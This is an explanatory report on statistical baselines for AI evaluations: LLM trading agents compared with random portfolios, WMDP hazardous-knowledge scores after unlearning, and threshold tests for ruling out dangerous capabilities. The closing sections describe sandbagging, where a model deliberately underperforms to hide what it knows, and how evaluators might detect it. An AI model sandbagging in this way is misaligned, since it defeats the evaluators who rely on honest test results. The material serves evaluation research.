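Suppose an agent buys one bank, which beats SPY by 1.0%, and sells one oil company, which trails SPY by 0.6%. Its average score is (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. Suppose also that buying the three other banks would have scored 1.4, 0.2 and −0.4, and selling the three other oil companies would have scored 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2. These give nine possible pairs, with averages from −0.3 to 1.3. Seven of the nine averages are below 0.8, so the agent's percentile rank is about 78.

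A second test covers whole portfolios. It replaces every holding with a random stock but keeps each holding's daily share of the money, repeats this 200 times, and compares the total returns with the agent's. Wang ran it once with stocks from the same sector and once with stocks from any sector.

| What Wang swapped | Source of the random stock | Mean percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | Same sector | 54 |
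| Holdings | Same sector | 48 |
| Holdings | Any sector | 55 |

Matching on sector removes credit for choosing the right industry. If an agent bought oil companies just before an oil boom, its random counterparts would hold oil companies too, and its rank would depend only on whether it chose the better ones. Swapping across all sectors restores that credit, so the difference between 48 and 55 could mean that the agents were slightly better than chance at choosing sectors, as Wang concludes.

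None of the three tests can detect good or bad timing, because the random portfolios have the same amount of money in stocks as the agents each day. The agents' timing in 2020 was poor. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. This did not lower their ranks, because the random portfolios had the same timing.

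Researchers use similar nulls for human investors. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) keeps the timing, sector and location of venture capital investments fixed and randomises the companies. It compares investors with what random allocation would produce at the same rank, so it avoids comparing the best of many investors with an average guesser. Even the best-performing portfolios did not exceed this benchmark.

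### Whether the ranks differ from 50

If an agent picks at random, its percentile rank is about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 28.9. The average of 91 independent ranks would have a standard error of 28.9/√91, or 3.0. An average rank of 54 is therefore 1.3 standard errors above 50, 48 is 0.7 below, and 55 is 1.7 above. None of these differences is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

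The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the 91 runs repeat the same model in the same period. Six models and three periods make only 18 combinations. If the runs within each combination all had the same rank, the standard error would be about 28.9/√18 = 6.8, and all three averages would be within one standard error of 50. Wang gives no intervals for these averages. The evidence that the agents chose sectors well is very weak.

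In the test of single decisions, 7 of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and 6 below the 5th. Wang calls this a wider spread than expected by chance, which would suggest that some agents were unusually good and others unusually bad. By chance, about 4.5 runs would land in each group, but the two groups would total 13 or more about 12% of the time even if the runs were independent.

The swap itself probably widens the spread too, because it draws a random *other* stock, never the agent's own choice. In a sector with only two stocks, the swap would always pick the one the agent rejected, and an agent that traded only in such sectors would always rank at 0 or 100. The benchmark has about five stocks per sector. If every sector had exactly five and the decisions were independent, about 10% of unskilled runs, or nine, would fall into each group, so the observed 7 and 6 are unremarkable.

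Decisions made on the same day are related, like questions about the same passage, so Wang treats each day's decisions as one cluster when calculating standard errors for average returns. Clustering matters because the study's 9,101 buys and sells fell on only about 140 days. In the five trading days after each decision, the trades returned an average of −0.10% relative to SPY, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%.

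Over longer horizons, the stocks the agents bought did little better than the ones they sold. After 20 trading days, the purchases were 1.01% ahead of SPY, with a t-statistic of 2.8 (the estimate divided by its standard error, which works much like a z-score). The stocks they had sold were also ahead, by 0.94%, because both groups came from a list of companies that did well. Comparing the purchases with SPY alone would have made the agents look skilled.

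The same weakness affects one of Wang's conclusions, that the agents tended to sell too early. The stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days (t = 2.2), but the whole list beat SPY by about 0.16% every five days, averaged over the three periods. About half of the 0.32% therefore reflects the list's average performance, and the rest is probably too small to be significant.

### Market exposure and stock selection

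Within a sector, stocks still differ in how strongly they follow the market and in style, such as whether they are growth stocks or recent winners. Wang used a regression to separate these exposures from stock selection:

agent's return − T-bill return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise.

T-bills are short-term government debt, and their return represents the return on cash. The market factor is SPY's return minus that of T-bills. The other three factors are the differences in return between small and large companies, between growth stocks and SPY, and between recent winners and losers. b₁, called beta, measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Alpha is the return that the exposures don't explain, and the null hypothesis is that it is zero.

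Suppose the market loses 20%, T-bills earn 2%, and an agent has a beta of 0.3 and no other exposures. The expected return without selection skill is 2 + 0.3 × (−20 − 2) = −4.6%. An agent that loses 4.6% therefore beats the index by more than 15 points with an alpha of zero. GPT-5.6 Luna's blind runs in 2022 were similar, with an average beta of 0.29 and a return of −3.7%.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their absolute size.

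Finding no significant alphas in 91 runs is less informative than it sounds. If the agents were unskilled and the runs independent, four or five alphas would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the runs clearly share much of their noise. If the runs amounted to only 18 independent results, there would be about a 40% chance of finding no significant alphas.

The average alpha is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang calculated this interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period instead of the individual runs. The interval barely extends above zero, so any positive average skill is probably very small. But the interval may still be too narrow, because all 18 combinations come from only three market periods.

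### Two runs of the same model

Two runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The seed determines the code names in blind runs, but the model's replies also vary by chance. When Wang repeated 24 runs with the same seed, in some cases after small changes to the program, the returns still differed by 5.4 points on average.

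In 2026, the best and worst models' average returns were 8.7 points apart. If returns are roughly normal, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With that standard deviation, six identical models with one run each would show a gap of about 12 points between the best and the worst. Some of the averages in Wang's comparison come from several runs, which reduces the gap expected by chance. But a ranking based on single runs would be mostly noise, and reporting only the best of several runs would inflate returns, just as reporting only the best of several prompts inflates scores.

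### Delaying the agent's actions

Yu and colleagues used a different null to test whether their 21 agents were guessing. They replaced each day's portfolio with the one the agent had held 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days earlier and recalculated the return. They reasoned that a delay should not systematically change a random trader's returns but should lower those of an agent that responds to current conditions.

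On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, the delay lowered returns by about 2%. Longer delays also lowered returns on stocks, but a two-day delay raised them by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues concluded that the agents "do not act randomly".

The evidence for this is thin. Yu and colleagues report the average change and the interquartile range across models, but no p-value. All the models traded in the same 50 days, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The published formula also leaves out days at both ends of the period, so for a 16-day delay it compares 18 days of trading with 50. The agents earned 3.6% on average in stocks, and a shorter period would lower that return even if the delay did no harm. On Polymarket they lost money on average, so the shorter period would favour the delayed portfolios.

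The null hypothesis is that an agent's current portfolio suits the current market no better than an old one. Even a clear rejection wouldn't show that the agent trades well. A simple rule that buys whatever rose yesterday could produce one, especially since the test includes no trading costs. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 agents lost money without any delay, and the average loss was 22%.

The conclusion that agents do not act randomly is therefore compatible with Wang's finding that they do no better than random choices. Wang's agents did not act randomly either, since all five models that traded regularly were significantly more likely to buy stocks with positive news. But the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the stocks' returns relative to SPY over the next five days, so the agents were responding consistently to something that did not help them, as in the signalling game.

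Wang checked this with a partial-input baseline that withheld the news. Without headlines, two of the models earned 0.3 points less on average (interval −3.4 to +2.7). With headlines about the wrong companies, they earned 2.2 points less (interval −5.3 to +1.1). These results show no sign of a large benefit from reading the news, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest one.

The two studies also test different skills. A delay changes both how much cash an agent holds on a given day and which stocks it owns, while Wang's swaps keep the cash fixed. An agent that moved into cash at the right moments but picked stocks at random could pass the delay test and still rank around 50 among the swaps.

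### Whether a small skill could be hiding

A single run in Wang's study is too short to detect most plausible skill. Its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 5% a year, an excellent result for a fund manager, would reach significance only about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 16 years of equally noisy data.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Kim and colleagues tested two earlier trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They included companies that were later delisted, to avoid survivorship bias. They estimated each system's alpha under two ways of selecting stocks, and none of the four estimates was significant (p-values between 0.345 and 0.477).

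FinAgent had an alpha of 6.6% a year when it traded stocks that had recently risen, but the p-value was 0.345. Even over two decades, returns were too noisy to distinguish an alpha this large from zero. The other three alpha estimates were negative.

Li and colleagues also found that both systems did significantly worse than buying and holding the same stocks. This comparison is unfair to the agents because low market exposure can be mistaken for a lack of skill. The systems' betas ranged from 0.20 to 0.76, so in a market that mostly rose, they would have trailed a fully invested portfolio even with average stock choices.

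Wang also did not test the strongest models available. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten stronger ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five of the ten beat the index, which rose 36.9%. After Zhu and colleagues subtracted the contributions of market and style, stock selection improved returns only for Claude Opus 4.7, by 0.2 percentage points over the whole period. It reduced the other nine models' returns by between 0.7 and 77.8 points.

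GPT-5.5 had the second-highest total return but ranked sixth on stock selection. The bottom four models did much worse than random selection, which would contribute about zero on average, and they also traded the most. Zhu and colleagues report averages over several seeds without standard errors, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the results don't support the idea that stronger models would have shown clear skill in Wang's test.

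Two common flaws in such tests would have made the agents look better than they are, so they can't explain the lack of visible skill. One is trading on news before it was published. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company results and bets against it after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the program matched headlines to prices by date, because many headlines came out after that day's closing price. With correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The other flaw is that a model's training data may include how the stocks moved. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given no data, its guesses about how individual stocks moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. Yet runs with real company names didn't produce more significant alphas than runs with the names hidden.

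Wang's agents had a hard task because news about the largest US companies spreads within minutes, and they traded at the next day's opening price, without tools or private information. An agent with a faster news feed, or one that trades small companies, might do better. The test on these 56 stocks could also have missed a small edge. The upper end of Wang's interval for a single decision is 0.09% over five days, which would compound to about 4.6% over 50 such periods, or roughly a year.

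Other tests give little reason to expect such an edge. In *MemTrial* (2026), which studies whether agents can learn from past trades, language models' portfolios did worse, after a penalty for risk, than an equal split among all the assets. On one dataset the gap was 0.17 to 0.27 percentage points a month, even with trading costs set to zero. Over six months, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two large groups of trading agents that customers had set up. Neither group showed any ability to predict price direction, and one lost money and did worse than a comparison group of ordinary retail traders.

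## Hazardous-knowledge tests where a score near chance is read as safety

On a test of hazardous knowledge, developers hope a model will do no better than random guessing. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its four-option questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote them to test knowledge that borders on dangerous information, and left out the most sensitive material. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) examines a version with 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

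Developers also use WMDP as a target for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. They measure the model's score before and after unlearning and try to bring it down to 25%, the chance level for four-option questions. *ICCU* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, describes a model "left at chance level" as the "desired outcome". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes the WMDP score as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten" the material.

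Li and colleagues wrote that models with low WMDP scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". But they warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", because threats change and no single score captures them all.

### How much knowledge a score near chance allows

Suppose a model answers 337 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly after unlearning, or 26.5%. A uniform guesser would average 318.25 correct answers with a standard deviation of 15.45, so the z-score is (337 − 318.25)/15.45 = 1.21. The one-sided p-value is about 0.12, so the test does not reject guessing. But a model with some knowledge might also score this high, and the p-value doesn't account for that.

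The 95% interval runs from 24.0% to 28.9%. The chance-corrected score at its upper end is (0.289 − 0.25)/0.75, or 5.2%, so the result is compatible with a model that knows the answers to about 66 questions and guesses the rest. Those 66 could all be on one topic. One of the six biology topics had 152 questions in the first version of the benchmark, so a model could know more than two fifths of that topic and still get an overall score that looks like guessing.

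Even a model that scores exactly 25% may have some hazardous knowledge, especially if the test is small and so has little power to detect it. The table shows the most knowledge consistent with the 95% interval.

| Questions | Upper end of the interval for a score of 25% | Share of answers the model could know | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 33.0% | 10.7% | 12 |
| 868 | 27.9% | 3.8% | 33 |
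| 1,273 | 27.4% | 3.2% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 25.8% | 1.1% | 113 |

These limits assume that the model gets 25% of the questions it doesn't know the answers to right by guessing. If plausible wrong options mislead it and it gets only 20% of those questions right, it could know 8% of the answers and still score 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.20 = 26.4%.

Researchers also describe scores as near chance when they are clearly above it. Li and colleagues tested their unlearning method, CUT, which changes a model's internal activity on hazardous text and is meant to preserve it on ordinary text.

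| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Cybersecurity before | Cybersecurity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |

Three of the four scores after unlearning that Li and colleagues called "near random accuracy" have z-scores between 3.5 and 4.9, even using the question counts of the later, smaller version of the test. Only Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score is compatible with guessing. The other three are strong evidence that the models were not choosing uniformly at random, but they don't show that any hazardous knowledge remained, because a model can beat 25% without it.

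### What an ignorant model would score

Someone who knows no hazardous biology can still use the answer options to do better than uniform guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which is 17 standard deviations above the 25% expected from uniform guessing. They also ran a partial-input baseline, in which three language models saw the options without the questions and scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%.

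All three models answered 405 of the questions correctly, or 31.8%. If their successes had been independent, they would all have been right on only 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 = 14%, so they were probably using many of the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868. The published figures imply that the three models still averaged about 30% on the remaining set without seeing the questions, so some clues remained.

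O'Brien and colleagues also trained models from scratch on text after filtering out documents related to the hazardous topics, to see whether this would keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge. Their scores suggest roughly how a model without that knowledge does on the test. The two filtered models scored 40% and 41% on the full set, compared with 53% for a model trained on unfiltered text. On the 868 questions, the filtered models scored 35% and 34%, and the unfiltered model scored 43%.

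Part of the filtered models' advantage over 25% came from comparing the options. When O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, on 1,076 questions that suited this format, the filtered models scored at about chance. The filters may have missed some relevant documents, and ordinary biology helps with some questions, so 40% is only an estimate of what a model without the hazardous knowledge would score on the full set, though a better one than 25%.

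A model that has lost only its hazardous knowledge should therefore score well above 25% on the full set. If unlearning brings a model's score down to 25%, the model has also stopped using clues that any careful reader could use. The training may have damaged its general ability in the subject, or taught it to answer badly whenever the subject comes up, in which case the knowledge could still be there.

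The results for CUT show damage of this sort. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52.4% to 22.9% on general virology questions from the MMLU benchmark, and from 63% to 50% on general computer security. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method removed too much. But when they trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the models' internal activity after unlearning, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the knowledge was no longer easy to read from the model, although a more complex classifier might have found more.

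Some other unlearning benchmarks replace the uniform guesser with a model retrained without the texts to be forgotten. On MUSE-Books, which uses chapters from novels, Hu and colleagues report that the average probability given to correct answers about the removed chapters was 0.594 for the original model and 0.289 for the retrained one. One unlearning method lowered it to 0.030, far below the retrained model's value, and Hu and colleagues classify this as over-forgetting. With zero as the baseline, the same result would look like almost complete success. Retraining a large model is expensive, which is presumably why few developers use this comparison for hazardous knowledge.

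### Questions that unlearning was never meant to affect

The cybersecurity questions have another problem, which is that some of them don't test dangerous knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of a sample of 128 fell into this group. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its expected score would be

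(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 30%.

The harmless questions tend to be more basic, so the model probably knew the answers to more than 58% of them. If it knew them all, it would score 37% after perfect unlearning.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the texts that developers use for unlearning contain the answers to the test questions. They searched for distinctive words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many matches were coincidences, with the word appearing in an unrelated context. Of five cybersecurity matches they read closely, only one involved the knowledge that the question tests. They estimated that the texts contain the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

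That estimate is rough, because one in five is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, and the five were the first matches in the list. But even at the upper limit of 46.1%, removing everything in the texts would leave most of the cybersecurity questions unaffected. Hu and colleagues' own method lowered the score by only 3 to 5 points. They point out that a larger drop can come from real removal or from wider disruption of the model's abilities.

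Clues in the answers may also affect the cybersecurity questions. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at 21 questions on which a model's accuracy had risen again after unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of them, compared with 1 of 7 other questions. They also found that the wording sometimes gave the answer away. The sample is too small to be conclusive. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.09 for the difference in length, and the idea of checking length came from patterns that a language model had noticed in the same questions.

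### Adding an "I don't know" option

The usual scoring method hides what an unlearned model is doing because it records an answer to every question, choosing whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. Even a model that can no longer write a sentence will therefore get about a quarter of the questions right.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option to each WMDP question, an apology for not knowing the answer. They tested Zephyr-7B before unlearning and after unlearning with either RMU, which alters the model's internal activity on hazardous text, or NPO, which trains the model to make unwanted text less likely.

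| Version of Zephyr-7B | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 12.4% |
| After RMU | 62.5% |
| After NPO | 94.2% |

With the usual four options, the model unlearned with NPO scored 26%, which looks like ideal unlearning because guessing would score about 25%. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, the model almost never chose any of the original four. When they asked it for written answers, it produced gibberish. They concluded that NPO had caused over-forgetting, and that the model scored 26% because its ability to select an answer had broken down.

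How often a model chooses "I don't know" depends on its willingness to decline as well as on its knowledge, and unlearning can change either. The 94.2% therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Before unlearning, the model did not use the option to admit ignorance. Its original score of 65.5% on biology corresponds to knowing about 54% of the answers and guessing the rest, yet it chose "I don't know" on only 12.4% of the questions.

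Two further measurements would help to separate them: how often the model declines harmless questions of similar difficulty, and how accurate it is on the questions it does answer. If the version after RMU were right on most of the 37.5% of questions for which it chose a letter, it would still have substantial knowledge, while being right on only a quarter of them would strengthen the case for real forgetting.

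*ICCU* uses a fifth option differently. It puts a list of rules in the prompt, and the model picks the extra option when a question matches one of them. By design, this pushes the expected accuracy on those questions towards 25%, whether or not the model knows the answers. The score shows how well the model recognises questions covered by the rules, which is useful for a refusal system but does not measure ignorance.

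### Testing against a stated threshold

In all of these tests, the null hypothesis is that the model is guessing, so a model passes unless there is strong evidence that it does better than chance. A small or careless test makes passing easier. A better test takes as its null hypothesis that the model succeeds at least as often as some stated threshold, and requires the developer to reject it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set out this approach for AI systems. The simplest case is a series of independent trials with no successes. If the model's true success rate were p₀, the probability of n failures in a row would be

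p = (1 − p₀)^n.

For a threshold of 5%, 59 failures are enough, because 0.95^59 = 0.0485. For a threshold of 1%, 299 are needed (0.99^299 = 0.0495). Each success raises the number of trials needed.

| Successes | Trials needed to rule out a rate of 5% | Trials needed to rule out a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The evaluator must fix the number of trials in advance. If a model succeeds once in 59 trials and the evaluator then extends the test to 93, the model has had two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly clearing it is above 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, which lets the evaluator look at the results after each trial. The evaluator compares how likely the results are under a high success rate and under a low one, and stops when they favor one rate strongly enough. When the capability is absent, this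 takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

A test can also be too small to clear a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 1% is well below a 5% threshold, but it has only a 55% chance of failing 59 times in a row. This error is at least a cautious one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too little data to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

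Evaluators usually test several capabilities at once. A Bonferroni correction that keeps the probability of wrongly clearing any of ten capabilities to 5% raises the number of failures required for each from 59 to 104. Evaluators need no correction if they clear the model only when it passes all ten tests, because the test for any dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of missing it.

The same approach works for WMDP if the threshold allows for guessing. A model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 28.75%. The probability that it gets 337 or fewer of 1,273 questions right is about 0.04, so a score of 26.5% rules out knowledge of 5% or more at the 5% significance level. (The earlier interval extended to 5.2% because it was two-sided.) The score doesn't rule out knowledge of 2%, since a model that knew that much would average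 26.5%.

Lucky guesses make multiple-choice questions an inefficient way to show that a model's knowledge is below a low threshold. With 1,273 questions, a model that was only guessing would have about a 31% chance of passing a test for knowledge of less than 2%. Ruling out knowledge of 1% or more with 80% power would take about 21,000 questions. If a task can't be completed by luck, 299 trials are enough for the 1% threshold, and a model with no ability would always pass the test.

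The threshold should depend on how much harm a success could cause and how many attempts people will make, so a statistical test can't determine it. At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, so even a low rate may be too high.

### Whether the model did its best

A threshold test puts an upper bound on the model's success rate under the test conditions. This bounds the model's ability only if the trials drew out its best effort. Suppose a model makes a real attempt in only half of the trials and fails the rest because it refuses or answers carelessly. A test that rules out an overall success rate of 5% or more then rules out only a rate of 10% or more in real attempts. If nobody knows how often the model really tried, its failures put no upper bound on its ability.

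More trials don't solve this problem, because each would share the same weakness. Repeating one badly worded prompt 299 times gives 299 failures whatever the model can do. The trials also have to cover the range of tasks that matter.

Evaluators can test for some causes of a low score other than missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models scored low because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 biology questions, and the filtered model still scored well below the unfiltered one. Unfamiliarity with the format is therefore unlikely to explain its lower score.

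Another check is to run the same trials on a model known to have the ability. If that model also fails, the test can't detect the ability, and the other model's failures are little evidence that it lacks it. In unlearning studies, the original model partly serves this purpose, since its high score shows that the questions can reveal the knowledge. But unlearning may change how a model responds to the questions as well as what it knows, so the check is weaker for the altered model.

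Refusals need separate treatment. Counting them as failures is reasonable for estimating how often an ordinary user would get help, but it makes a model that can do the task but declines look the same as one that can't.

### Scores below chance

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Clinicians face a similar problem with patients who may be feigning memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that clinicians use forced-choice tests on which someone with no memory of the material would score at chance. For example, a patient might see 50 pictures and later have to pick each one out of a pair.

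A patient who remembers nothing should get about 25 right, and has a 3% probability of getting 18 or fewer (p = 0.03). A score that low suggests that the patient recognises the pictures and is avoiding them, but it would be a clear failure on a test in which only high scores count as evidence of knowledge.

Many people who feign memory loss don't score this low, so clinicians combine several tests. A person who knows every answer can also score at chance. On a four-option test, a model that knew every answer but gave the right one on only a random quarter of the questions would average 25%, the same as a model that knew nothing.

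Four-option questions also make avoidance harder to detect, because scores have less room to fall below chance. Suppose a test-taker avoids the right answer on 30% of 50 questions and guesses on the rest. With two options, the expected score is 35%, and the probability of a significantly low result (18 or fewer correct answers) is about 62%. With four options, the expected score is 17.5%, the cut-off is 7 correct answers, and the probability falls to about a third.

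A score below chance is also harder to interpret for language models. Cacioli notes that it can result from how the options are structured or how a program extracts the answers. The choice of questions can also push scores below chance, as it probably did in MedQA-MM, where models without the images scored 5.2%. An evaluator who sees such a score should check the answer key and the scoring program before concluding that a model is hiding knowledge.

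In a preregistered study, Cacioli told small models to underperform and found no scores significantly below chance, so a model that doesn't score significantly below chance isn't necessarily performing as well as it can.
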